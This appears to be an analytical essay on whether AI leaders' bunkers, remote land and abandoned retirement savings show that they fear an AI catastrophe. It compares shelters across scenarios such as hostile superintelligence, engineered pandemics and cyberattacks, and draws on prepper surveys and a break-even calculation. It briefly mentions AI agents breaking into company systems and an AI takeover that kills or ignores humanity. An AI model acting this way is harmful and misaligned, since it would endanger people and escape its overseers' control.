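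The complaint describes the memo about buying Nauru as one exchanged between Sam Bankman-Fried's brother, Gabriel, and an officer of the FTX Foundation, FTX's charitable arm. It doesn't say which of the two wrote the memo, but many readers believe Sam did. Biopolitical Times' *Ineffective Altruism, Apocalypse, and Human Genetic Enhancement* reproduces a Quartz passage saying that he "had chalked out" the purchase himself. FTX's lawyers were using the complaint to show that the defendants had wasted the company's money, and they quoted the fragments of the memo that sounded worst.

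The quoted parts of the memo don't specify the danger. The range of deaths rules out extinction, since 99.99% of eight billion people dying would leave 800,000 alive. The memo describes what researchers on global catastrophes call a refuge, a shelter meant to keep a group alive so that it can help rebuild. The danger could be a nuclear war, a pandemic, or an AI disaster that didn't kill everyone. A pandemic seems the best guess, because Gabriel Bankman-Fried ran a lobbying group called Guarding Against Pandemics. An island that can close its airport is also particularly well suited to a pandemic, and Nauru kept COVID-19 from spreading among its people until 2022. It would be a poor place to wait out a long collapse of trade, since it imports most of its food and phosphate mining has stripped much of its interior.

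The plan is linked to AI through the people around it. The Korea Daily mentions Nauru in an article about AI "doomers" and notes that Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in Anthropic, but that investment is not evidence of what a memo written by other people was about. Effective altruists did worry about AI, and the officer may have had it in mind along with other dangers.

Nobody carried out the plan. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and there is no sign that anyone bought land or built anything on Nauru. The brothers would not have spent their own savings anyway, so the memo is even weaker evidence of willingness to pay than Henry's tent.

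### People who stopped saving

Some people who take AI very seriously have cut back on ordinary preparations for the future. Nate Soares no longer saves for retirement, and Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that he had stopped too. Holistic News reports that Bricken stopped because he finds it hard to imagine the money sitting in an account until he is 60, when he expects everything to look completely different.

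Soares's choice fits his expectation of extinction, which is a reason to spend money early but not to build a shelter. Henry's tent is sensible only because he also pictures a disaster with survivors. If his 50% were a chance of extinction, it would be a reason to skip the tent and perhaps enjoy the time left. Two people could therefore give the same percentage and behave in opposite ways, so a shelter is better evidence of which disaster its owner imagines than of how likely he thinks it is.

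James Norris is an awkward case for this reasoning. He believes that AI will lead to human extinction if nothing changes, yet he has built what he calls a "survival sanctuary" at a secret location in Southeast Asia. He may also think a smaller disaster is possible, or hope that a few people could hold out even against a superintelligence. His business includes helping other people set up similar places, so the sanctuary also serves as advertising. In his manifesto, he calls for a halt to advanced AI until its makers can prove it safe, which would do more to prevent extinction than a sanctuary would.

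Giving up on saving isn't a clear sign of despair, though, because people might also do it if they expect everyone to be rich. Bricken's explanation, as Holistic News relays it, is as consistent with that expectation as with the belief that everyone will be dead. Elon Musk gives the optimistic reason. To Vima, a Greek newspaper that republishes Wall Street Journal articles, quotes him as saying of retirement savings, "It won't matter." He expects AI to provide healthcare and entertainment, and he doubts that money would have a purpose if nothing were scarce.

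Others see AGI as a reason to save. Haroon Choudery, a former data specialist at Facebook, told Price that he had only a few years left to build up wealth for himself and his children before AGI made work like his irrelevant. Choudery and Bricken both expect AI to change everything soon, but Choudery is saving hard and Bricken has stopped, so an observer could infer very little about their beliefs from their bank balances alone. Stopping may also cost Bricken less than it costs Soares if Bricken holds shares in Anthropic, which went public in November 2026.

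### Few people, with little say over AI companies

The people who say they are preparing for AI are a small and unusual sample. One uses a pseudonym, two sell shelters or advice about them, and those seeking land at Anthropic are neither named nor counted. Price sought out people who had changed their lives because of AI, so his article cannot show how many AI researchers have changed nothing. Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative group.

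Many more people in the AI laboratories fear AI than prepare for it. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, one of the colleagues who backed Jacob Coxon when he resigned from Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. If many of Anthropic's 3,500 employees share that belief and only a handful have looked at land, most of the people who hold it have not done so. An AI researcher without a refuge may therefore be as worried as Henry.

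The known preparers also do not run the companies. Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026) ("Anthropic, the company of fake humans") describes how Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes through one special share. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela and the scientist Jared Kaplan. None of the reports about remote land names any of the seven. Kaplan is said to believe that people would certainly lose a conflict with AI, in which case a remote shelter would be pointless. He has also defended the company's decision to drop a firm promise not to train a catastrophically dangerous model, arguing that Anthropic stopping would do no good. An early employee may own enough shares to buy a valley in Montana but have no effective vote on such decisions.

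Employees who want to change what the companies do can argue with their managers, speak in public or leave. Coxon left, and so did Robert O'Callahan, a developer at Google DeepMind whose team worked on making AI faster and much cheaper. The Korea Daily quotes his blog post of 24 September 2026, in which he wrote that he did not think this was good for people at present, and added that nobody could be certain superintelligence would destroy humanity. Both men gave up jobs in one of the best-paid industries in the world, and resigning, unlike buying a filtered tent, would not help them in an ordinary pandemic.

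## Which AI dangers a shelter could protect against

Henry wants a filtered tent because he fears a germ designed with AI, but other AI disasters would require different preparations. The table gives rough judgements for five AI disasters. The durations are guesses, based mostly on similar past disasters.

| Danger | Likely duration | Stockpile | Remote land | Sealed shelter | Guarded compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
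| Hostile superintelligence | Permanent | No use | Little use, unless the AI ignores survivors | A delay at best | No use |
| Engineered pandemic | One to three years | Useful | Good, if nobody visits | Best, if people enter in time | Risky, since staff can carry germs in |
| Cyberattack on power, water and payments | Hours to weeks, perhaps months | Usually enough | Good, with a well and solar panels | Adds nothing | Useful only if disorder follows |
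| War between states over AI | Weeks of fallout, perhaps years of hunger | Essential | Good, if far from targets | Good against fallout if underground | Little use |
| Unrest after mass job loss | Days for a riot, years for its cause | Some use | Good | Adds nothing | Best |

### Superintelligence and the Mars conversation

The best-known argument that nobody can hide from a superintelligence comes from a 2012 conversation at Elon Musk's rocket factory between Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. According to Maureen Dowd's 2017 account in Vanity Fair, Musk said that people needed a colony on Mars partly as somewhere to go if AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis answered that the AI would simply follow them.

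Later accounts disagree about who raised the danger. Drawing on Hassabis's own recollections, Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Musk wanted Mars as insurance against a world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation, and that Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk was silent for almost a minute, then promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. This account is the closest to first-hand, but it doesn't include Hassabis's reported reply that AI would follow Musk to Mars. That reply does appear in a New York Times version, according to Gizmodo, and in Peter Thiel's retelling, which UnHerd (2025) quotes as "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars". Hassabis probably said something of the kind, but the exact words are uncertain.

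If Isaacson is right, Musk was planning his refuge before he had thought much about AI, and only later gave AI as a reason for it. In the spring of 2023 he told Isaacson that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing", and speculated about settling it before an AI apocalypse. Thiel says that Musk lost faith in Mars as an escape in 2024, and Gizmodo quotes him recalling Musk's words, "There's nowhere to go". But Thiel was talking about politics, and the AI that would follow Musk to Mars in his account is a "woke" one, not one that would exterminate people. People might also send AI to Mars deliberately, since by October 2026 Musk was saying that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

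Hassabis's argument is sound as a matter of physics. A radio signal reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, while people take eight or nine months to get there. A colony would rely on computers for its air and on Earth for spare parts, so it could hardly cut itself off.

A bunker on Earth would be easier still to reach. Its air intake, heat and construction could all reveal it. A reporter learned about Zuckerberg's shelter from public records, and a superintelligence would presumably do at least as well. It could then block the air intake or wait for the food to run out. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, lists runaway AI with alien invasion as an "overkill" disaster because it could probably destroy any survivors easily. He spends only a couple of sentences on this, so it is more an assumption than a finding, but it is hard to dispute if the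 AI is far more capable than people and its goal is to kill everyone. Altman seems to have assumed much the same in 2023 when he said that no shelter would help.

### An AI that leaves survivors

An AI disaster might not kill everyone. An AI somewhat less capable than a superintelligence could kill a great many people before others shut it down. It would have to use germs, weapons or sabotage, and a shelter can help against those.

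A slow loss of control is harder to prepare for. If companies and governments handed over decisions to AI bit by bit, there might be no particular day to go underground. Anyone who went early would miss the years when human objections could still make a difference.

The AI might instead be indifferent to people who were too few and too remote to get in its way. This possibility gives the owner of a distant farm the most hope, but it is not very reassuring, because people have wiped out many species without meaning to, by taking over their land. An AI that covered the continents with power stations, or changed the climate, could starve survivors without noticing them. The danger could also last indefinitely, so a stockpile would eventually run out. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) describes the kind of refuge that might last, which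 is independent of the Earth's surface and could make its own food by chemical synthesis. None of the shelters that journalists attribute to technology leaders comes close to this.

Nobody knows how likely anyone would be to survive an AI catastrophe. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, published an argument that extinction is much less likely than a lesser catastrophe for every global danger its author knew of, with the possible exception of advanced AI. So the observation that disasters usually leave survivors may not apply to AI. A billionaire who fears superintelligence could still reasonably buy a shelter for the small chance of being overlooked.

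### A pandemic engineered with AI

Shelters are better suited to a pandemic than to any other AI danger. An AI model could guide a person with little training through making a known virus, or help an expert design a worse one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, and the American government's AI plan proposed that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

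Most respiratory viruses spread mainly between people who are close together. A remote cabin stocked with food would protect its owner almost as well as a tent with filtered air, if nobody visited. A guarded compound could be worse than an ordinary house, because guards and cooks who go home to their families could bring the virus back with them.

When people enter a shelter may matter more than the filters. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, considers an engineered microbe that people pass on long before they feel ill. Someone who fled to a shelter on hearing the news might already be infected. He proposes keeping the shelter occupied at all times and quarantining newcomers for at least a few weeks. By this standard Altman's 2016 plan was poor, because he and Thiel could have infected each other on the flight to New Zealand. Someone like Henry could do better by going into his tent at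 the first rumour of an outbreak, though he would have to do so for many false alarms.

The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about a year after the outbreak began. Three years of food therefore looks like a sensible stockpile for a new virus, but it might not be enough for mirror bacteria, which could persist in soil and water indefinitely.

A whole country can also serve as a refuge. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) ranked 20 island states, and Australia, New Zealand and Iceland came out best. An island that closes its border in time can protect millions of people while they go on working, farming and seeing doctors. A passport and a house in an ordinary New Zealand town may therefore be better protection than a billionaire's tent, which offers none of this.

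### A cyberattack on power, water and payments

AI can help attackers find flaws in software and exploit many of them at once, including flaws in the systems that control power stations. During a long power cut, water pumps stop when their backup power runs out, and shops cannot take cards.

Past attacks suggest that most blackouts caused by hacking would be short. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by operating switches by hand. An attack that physically wrecked large transformers would be much worse, since replacements can take a year or more to arrive.

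In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI would almost certainly make break-ins more effective over the following two years. That November Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems. These two incidents show that AI can carry out much of an intrusion. Neither caused a power cut, so they are weaker evidence that AI could bring down the grid.

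A household needs stored water, tinned food, batteries and some cash to get through a power cut of days or weeks. Altman listed water and batteries among his supplies in 2016. Land with its own well and solar panels would supply a household during a longer outage. A sealed shelter adds no further protection in either case, and its ventilation fan needs electricity.

### War between states over AI

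A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead through AI might attack first. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta a few months later, argued that states would sabotage rival projects, if necessary by bombing data centres. They thought this threat would deter anyone from racing ahead. The threat might also start a war. The American and Chinese presidents took a related danger seriously enough to agree in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

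A war over AGI could destroy only a few data centres, in which case only people who worked near them would need protection. Sutskever proposed a bunker for this kind of conflict, to protect scientists from governments that wanted AGI.

In a nuclear war, a solid basement would save many people outside the blast zones. Radiation from fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. A level of 1,000 units after one hour falls to about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. Filters keep out the dust, but stopping the radiation takes thick earth or concrete. Altman's reinforced basements would therefore be far better than Henry's tent, but Altman would have to be at home. Beckstead notes that even officials with government bunkers might not reach them between the warning and the missiles' arrival.

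Most people might survive the attack itself. Beckstead cites a 1979 American government study estimating that an all-out war with the Soviet Union would kill 35 to 77% of Americans and 20 to 40% of the Soviet population in the first 30 days. Hunger could then kill many more if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests for several years.

The far south would be the best place to shelter. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different regions would cope with global catastrophes, notes that the southern hemisphere has no nuclear-armed states and that the sea keeps island temperatures steadier. Nick Wilson also thinks New Zealand is relatively well placed to survive a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, according to the University of Otago. But even there, life would not be comfortable. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*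 estimates that New Zealand's present frost-resistant crops could supply 74% of the population's dietary energy without a nuclear winter, but only 29% in a severe one. The same study finds that growing wheat and carrots on 38% of existing cropland could feed everyone at a reduced but tolerable level in the worst case. A rich immigrant's survival might therefore depend less on a private shelter than on whether the government got farmers to plant the right crops.

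### Unrest after mass job loss

In this scenario AI works as intended and companies use it to replace workers faster than those workers can find other jobs. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push American unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. The American government responded mildly that summer, asking the Department of Labor in its AI plan to set up a research hub on AI's effects on jobs.

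Job losses on this scale would be painful, but they do not usually destroy a society. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, which led to hunger marches and strikes but did not bring down the government. Individual riots are also brief, and the one in Los Angeles in 1992 lasted about six days.

Guards and walls help most here, because the danger is other people. The leaders of AI companies are also more at risk of attack than their neighbours, as the alleged attack on Altman's house in April 2026 suggests. An owner who could stay far from cities for a few weeks would be nearly as safe without guards or walls. A compound is less reliable for years of hardship, since it depends on staff who have relatives outside.

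### How many people a refuge can hold, and for how long

Researchers who study refuges ask whether a shelter could help humanity recover, which is a stricter test than whether it could save its owner. Beckstead argues that a refuge would pass this test only if a global catastrophe happened, the people inside survived it, and they could help civilisation recover when people outside could not. He thinks very few disasters meet all three conditions. Earthquakes and hurricanes are much too small to be global catastrophes, and runaway AI is too large for a refuge to help. Even after an engineered pandemic, the people in a refuge would probably not be the only survivors, because more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live in places that are hard for a disease to reach.

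A private buyer can ignore the last condition, because a hurricane that poses no threat to humanity may still kill a family on Kauai. Beckstead's doubts about refuges are therefore not a reason to think private shelters are foolish.

Existing shelters can hold many people for a fairly short time. According to Beckstead, Switzerland has room for its entire population, with four and a half months of food. An American nuclear submarine carries more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* proposes adapting such vessels, which already resist radiation and keep out germs. Vivos, a company that sells places in shared bunkers, had about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by 2012 and promised a year of food.

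Jebari wants something much more durable. His refuges would each house about 150 people underground, with supplies for at least a few decades, indoor farms and a small nuclear reactor. Inhabitants would be chosen by lot, like jurors, and serve for about a year at a time. He bases his rough cost estimate on a $2 billion submarine with a crew of 155, and allows that a refuge could cost ten times as much. Even that would be cheap next to his estimate for a Moon colony of 80 people, about $700 billion plus $150 billion a year, and he expects settling Mars to cost more. Jebari argues that refuges could prevent extinction in a wide range of disasters. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* cites both him and Beckstead for the view that most catastrophes are too small or too large for refuges to matter, which is a fair summary only of Beckstead.

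At $2 billion, a refuge like Jebari's would have cost Zuckerberg about 1.5% of his fortune in 2023, so he could have afforded one. But nothing in the published plans for Kauai suggests decades underground, and neither do Altman's basements or Henry's three years of food. From the outside, these people appear to be preparing for disasters that end within weeks, months or a few years.

### What this implies about the owners' beliefs

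A shelter is modest evidence that its owner takes survivable disasters seriously, whether or not AI causes them, but only weak evidence that the owner expects extinction.

A person without a shelter may still be worried about AI. Someone worried about unrest might hire guards instead, and someone worried about a pandemic might fund vaccine research. Someone who fears an uncontrollable superintelligence has little reason to want a shelter.

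## Other explanations: how common preparing is, what it costs and whom it protects against

Many people who seldom think about AI also store food or build shelters. The base rate is the share of a whole group that prepares in these ways, whatever its members believe. An AI leader's shelter is evidence of a fear of AI only if people with that fear prepare more often than similar people without it.

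### How many ordinary people prepare

Some of the best American figures come from an online survey of 7,604 adults that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran in February and March 2023. FEMA's *2023 National Household Survey on Disaster Preparedness* (2024) reports that 51% thought they were prepared for a disaster, and that 48% had assembled or updated emergency supplies in the past year, up from 33% the year before. Money made some difference, since 41% of people FEMA classed as disadvantaged had assembled or updated supplies, compared with 50% of everyone else.

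In the survey, 77% of people thought a disaster was likely to affect them. Of these, 91% had taken at least one of twelve basic steps to prepare, compared with 73% of the others. This gives a likelihood ratio of 91 ÷ 73, or about 1.25, so learning that someone had taken a step would raise the chance that they expected a disaster from 77% to about 81%. Having come across advice on preparing predicted whether people had taken a step better than expecting a disaster did. Among those who had come across advice, 92% had taken a step, compared with 38% of those who had not.

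A bunker could be much stronger evidence than these steps, some of which are as easy as signing up for alerts. But the survey asked about disasters in general, and the ratio for one particular cause, such as AI, would probably be even lower, because the same tinned food and batteries are useful whatever the cause.

A stricter measure counts only people who say they could live at home for at least 31 days without public water, power or transport. Chris Ellis, an American army officer who studies preparedness, uses this measure in *Prepper demographics updated with 2020 FEMA survey data*. He estimates that 14.9 million people met it in 2020, or nearly 6%, up from about 4% in 2017. They were about as educated as everyone else and earned only a few thousand dollars a year more. People on American islands, including Hawaii, could last 15.7 days on average, compared with 10.8 on the mainland. Ellis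 suspects that islanders prepare more because they cannot easily flee, which would also apply to a billionaire on Kauai.

In *‘Resilient Citizens’ Empowers Americans to Embrace Preparedness* (2025), an article promoting his book, Ellis says that the number of Americans who could last a month doubled from under 10 million in 2017 to over 20 million in 2023. Part of the increase may not be real, because FEMA reworded the question in 2021 and Ellis had to combine people's answers about power and water to get a comparable figure. The 2024 survey is even harder to compare. TruePrepper's *Prepping Statistics and Demographics* reports that 69% of people said they had supplies, and that 18% of those could last more than a month. A rise from 48% to 69% in one year suggests a change in the questions more than a change in behaviour. TruePrepper also says that FEMA has removed the data from its website,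 so it will be difficult to tell whether Americans have prepared more since the AI boom began.

Spending on preparation follows the news. Finder's *Doomsday prepper statistics* reports that 20% of American adults had spent money on it in the year before January 2020, 45% in the year before January 2021 and 29% in the year before early 2023. In the second survey, a quarter of all respondents gave COVID-19 as their only reason. Finder counts money put into a savings account as preparation, so many of these people would not call themselves preppers. In the 2023 survey, 35% of men, 23% of women and 39% of people born between 1981 and 1996 had spent something. Altman, Amodei, Sutskever and Zuckerberg are all men born in those years, so an observer should expect them to prepare somewhat more than average even before considering their views on AI.

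Preparing is common outside America too. YouGov's *Prepping* (2025) found that about 60% of 1,030 Danes had taken some practical step at home.

### What preppers say they fear

Stockpiling for months rather than days doesn't necessarily reflect more extreme beliefs. Michael Mills, a researcher at the University of Kent, spent time with 39 people who stockpiled on this scale in 18 American states between March and November 2014, often staying for several days. Mills (2018), in *Preparing for the Unknown… Unknowns*, reports that none of them predicted an apocalypse. They expected any disaster to be temporary and weren't sure one would come at all. Ten described their supplies as an "insurance policy". Most had enough for no more than a few months, and only one married couple had a bunker.

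They also rarely prepared for only one danger. They listed terrorism, foreign wars, disease, damage to the power grid, natural disasters and economic collapse, and thought at least one of these was likely enough to matter. The lists changed with the news. Of the 39, 32 brought up Ebola and the militant group ISIS, that year's two biggest disaster stories, without being asked about either. Altman's 2016 list of dangers is similar. People in Silicon Valley hear about the dangers of AI all the time, so a prepper there would naturally put AI on the list, but he might have bought the same supplies if nobody had ever mentioned it.

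Mills found his subjects through prepping websites, and people who agree to host an academic may be more moderate than those who refuse, or may want to seem so. Surveys of larger groups are less reassuring. *On Post-apocalyptic and Doomsday Prepping Beliefs* (Fetterman et al., 2019) reports seven studies with 1,034 people in total. Those who expected the worst of a post-collapse world and saw a need to prepare for it tended to be more cynical, paranoid and prone to conspiracy beliefs, and less agreeable and less humble. They were also more likely to favour a society in which some groups dominate others.

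In *A conversation with Adam Fetterman*, the psychologist told the European Journal of Personality that fear of other people seems to underlie belief in the need to prepare, although his studies could not test what causes it. This belief rose just after Britain voted to leave the European Union and again after Donald Trump's election in 2016. Some people rather wanted a collapse, to see how they would survive it. Altman gave a similar explanation for his own supplies, which he attributed to "little boy survival fantasies".

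*Preparedness Behavior and the Apocalypse* did find a strong link between apocalyptic beliefs and disaster preparation in an American survey from early 2021. This is compatible with Mills's findings, because people who expect the end may prepare more than others and still be a minority of those who prepare. But such beliefs are common. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes a study by Matthew Billet and colleagues in which nearly one in three of 1,409 American adults expected the world to end in their lifetime. The researchers deliberately recruited people from a mix of religions, so the national share may differ. People who thought the end was near were more willing to support extreme measures against global dangers, such as spending a huge part of the national budget on them. For an AI leader, the closest equivalent would be calling for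 a halt to AI development.

### Rich people outside technology

None of these surveys can describe billionaires. The United States has roughly 900 of them among some 260 million adults, so only about one in forty random surveys the size of FEMA's would include any.

Rich people have long built shelters for reasons unrelated to AI. In the 1970s Girard Henderson, a director of the cosmetics company Avon, built a house 26 feet beneath Las Vegas because he feared nuclear war. Tyler Allen, a Florida property developer who worried about social conflict, told Evan Osnos that he had paid $3 million for an apartment in the Kansas missile silo. The five men who questioned Rushkoff about bunkers came mostly from hedge funds.

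Rich people in other fields also buy guarded homes. Quiroz-Gutierrez names the financier Carl Icahn, the retired American football player Tom Brady and the car dealer Norman Braman among the residents of Indian Creek, the island near Miami where Zuckerberg was reportedly buying a house. About 84 people live there, and homes start at about $60 million.

These examples show that people can prepare without fearing AI, but not how common this is. No published study seems to compare how often AI leaders and equally rich people in other industries prepare. Without such a comparison, tech leaders' property is weak evidence for Harrison Dupré's claim that the race to build AI has "ignited a new wave of existential fear among the tech elite".

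Even a good survey might not settle the matter. Suppose 60% of AI leaders and 50% of other billionaires own a hideaway. A survey would need nearly 400 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, and far fewer than 400 people run large AI companies. A survey of so few people could reveal only a large gap, such as 80% against 30%.

### The lowest chance of disaster that justifies a shelter

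The break-even probability is a better measure of a shelter owner's fear than the shelter's price, which people sometimes use. It is the lowest chance of disaster at which a preparation is worth its cost to the buyer. The calculation below uses illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

Assume first that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, as the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. Losing 1% of a fortune then hurts a billionaire exactly as much as losing 1% of its savings hurts an ordinary household. If f is the share of wealth that the buyer spends, the loss of satisfaction is −ln(1 − f), however rich the buyer is. Assume next that surviving the disaster is worth as much as avoiding the loss of half one's wealth, which comes to ln 2, or about 0.69. Assume last that the shelter works half the time. If the chance of disaster is p, the expected gain from the shelter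 is p × 0.5 × ln 2. The purchase breaks even when the gain equals the loss:

p = −ln(1 − f) ÷ (0.5 × ln 2)

The first two rows of the table use a round $200 billion for Zuckerberg's fortune. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the entities that hold his and Priscilla Chan's stake in the company owned about 315.8 million shares in October 2026, which would be worth $200 billion at about $633 each. The third row uses a household with $500,000. The last two columns each change one assumption.

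| Purchase | Share of wealth | Break-even probability | If the shelter works one time in ten | If survival is worth avoiding the loss of 90% of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million shelter | 0.005% | 0.014% | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| $300 million estate | 0.15% | 0.43% | 2.2% | 0.13% |
| $5,000 of supplies | 1% | 2.9% | 14.5% | 0.87% |

The household needs to think a disaster about 200 times as likely as the owner of the $10 million shelter does, although it spends a tiny fraction of the money. These probabilities cover the whole time the buyer expects to keep the shelter. Over 30 years, 0.43% is about one chance in 7,000 each year.

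A purchase therefore sets only a minimum for the buyer's estimate of the danger, and for a very rich person that minimum is close to zero. For someone with $200 billion, what Altman called "some tiny amount of tail risk" would be enough to justify a bunker. Henry, the pseudonymous AI researcher who wants a filtered tent, plans to spend far less, but his budget is stronger evidence of his beliefs. If he had $500,000, spending $10,000 would make sense only if he thought the chance of a disaster in which the tent could help was at least 5.8%.

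By the same formula, someone with $200 billion who put the chance of a survivable disaster at 10% should be willing to pay up to 3.4% of that fortune, or $6.8 billion, for an even chance of surviving. Zuckerberg has spent a small fraction of that on Kauai. That amount isn't evidence of terror, but it doesn't prove that he is calm either, since he may think that spending more wouldn't help.

A shelter can be worth buying for a very rich person who thinks it probably won't work. If it had one chance in a hundred of saving its owner from a hostile superintelligence, the $10 million version would break even at a 0.7% chance of that disaster. So a billionaire who was almost as doubtful about shelters as Altman might still build one.

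Pleasure and resale value lower the break-even probability further, because they reduce the real cost. If the owner of the $300 million estate never needed the shelter and could sell the property for $270 million, he would lose only $30 million, and the break-even probability would fall from 0.43% to 0.043%. Expensive land often sells well. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a vacant lot on Indian Creek fetched $105 million in 2025, although a concrete room under a Hawaiian ranch might add little to the price. If the owner enjoys the place enough to have bought it anyway, as Altman says of Big Sur, the break-even probability is zero and the purchase is no evidence of what he expects.

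The assumptions are crude. Most people would give up far more than half their wealth to stay alive, which would lower the thresholds in the middle column, but many shelters would work less than half the time, which would raise them. Few buyers calculate anything, and Reid Hoffman's description of the knowing winks between owners suggests that some buy partly because their friends have.

### Guards, safe rooms and the killing of Brian Thompson

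Rich and famous people also need protection from individuals, such as stalkers, kidnappers and people with a grudge. This motive is better documented than most because American public companies must disclose what they spend to protect their top executives at home and on private trips. Facebook spent nearly $20 million on security for Zuckerberg and his family in 2018, about twice as much as in 2017. By 2023 the company, now called Meta, was spending about $23 million a year. At that rate, 13 years of protection would cost as much as the whole Kauai estate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more than $8 million on security for Sundar Pichai in 2024. Amazon spent $1.6 million a year on security for Jeff Bezos for many years.

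Spending on Zuckerberg's security doubled in 2018, long before he announced that he wanted to build AGI. That was the year of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Meta has told shareholders that people who are angry with the company direct their anger at him. But shareholders pay for the guards, so the amounts reflect how much danger Meta's directors think he is in, not what he would pay himself.

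On 4 December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a Manhattan hotel where he was about to meet investors. Thompson had no bodyguard with him. The words on the cartridge cases echoed a common complaint about how insurers avoid paying claims, and some people celebrated the killing online. Companies in many industries then reviewed how they protected their executives. UnitedHealth, the insurer's parent company, disclosed spending about $1.7 million on executive security that year.

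Thompson's death may have influenced what AI leaders have bought since, but it came too late to explain the best-known cases. Wired had published the plans for Zuckerberg's shelter a year earlier, and Altman had already mentioned his "structures". A shelter also would not have saved Thompson, who was walking along a street when he was killed.

AI leaders now have more reason to worry about being attacked at work or at home. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a warning that a man once involved with the protest group Stop AI might intend to hurt people there. The group said it had cut ties with him and was committed to non-violence. Five months later, Altman's house was allegedly firebombed. Musk's work for the Trump administration also led people to vandalise Tesla cars and showrooms in 2025.

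Against an intruder, a family needs a safe room with a strong door, its own air supply and a way to call for help. The room only has to hold out until the police arrive. Altman's reinforced basements would work very well for this, particularly if they are under the house where he usually sleeps. The concrete-filled door of the Kauai shelter would too, but the shelter's 5,000 square feet is more space than anyone needs while waiting for the police.

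Personal security does not explain other preparations well. Remote land takes its owner further from the police, and three years of food does not protect against a stalker. It also does not explain why junior people would prepare. Few attackers would recognise Henry or an early employee of Anthropic, so their wish for a tent or a cabin is more likely to come from fear of a general disaster.

AI can be an indirect reason for such preparations, because public fear of the technology may put its makers in danger. An AI executive could need a safe room because other people think AI will kill them, even if he is sure that it won't. He would be in a similar position to the investors who worried about "the pitchforks" in 2017, except that people would fear for their lives as well as their jobs.

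### Whether displays of dread are marketing

A more cynical explanation is that AI leaders express fear because it makes their products seem powerful. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk joined calls to slow AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asks whether such warnings are hype to attract investment. She adds that the people who profit from AI would also profit from money spent on making it safe. Her main argument is that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing the harm that AI already does. She points to bans on AI in classrooms and mass opposition to data centres as signs that the public has begun to object.

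Some of her own evidence counts against both ideas. She notes that AI shares fell during that wave of warnings, whereas a company courting investors would want them to rise, although a few days of trading are weak evidence about the longer run. And if the warnings were meant to distract people from data centres, the opposition she describes suggests that they were not working very well. The warnings could also be a distraction without being intended as one, since an executive can sincerely fear extinction and also find it a more comfortable subject than his company's electricity use.

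Lennard is writing about public warnings, which cost nothing and reach millions of people. Her argument is much harder to apply to shelters, because an advertisement needs an audience and the owners of the most substantial shelters have mostly tried to avoid one. Zuckerberg was secretive about his project, and both he and Altman denied having a bunker. Advertising a bunker would also contradict Zuckerberg's public message, since he has spent years telling people that fears of an AI catastrophe are exaggerated.

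Marketing is a better explanation for talk about shelters. Altman described his supplies in front of a New Yorker writer in 2016, when OpenAI was a new non-profit that needed attention, staff and donors. But he was listing his hobbies at the time, so a sales pitch seems unlikely. Marketing is a more plausible explanation for Sutskever's remark about a bunker, because he gave up nothing by making it and it flattered the newly hired researchers who heard it.

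The people who openly advertise shelters, such as Ulrik Horn and James Norris, have something to sell, and they benefit whenever a newspaper reports that the builders of AI are digging bunkers. Zuckerberg may have hoped the secrecy on Kauai would make people more curious, but that would have depended on a local reporter requesting the planning records.
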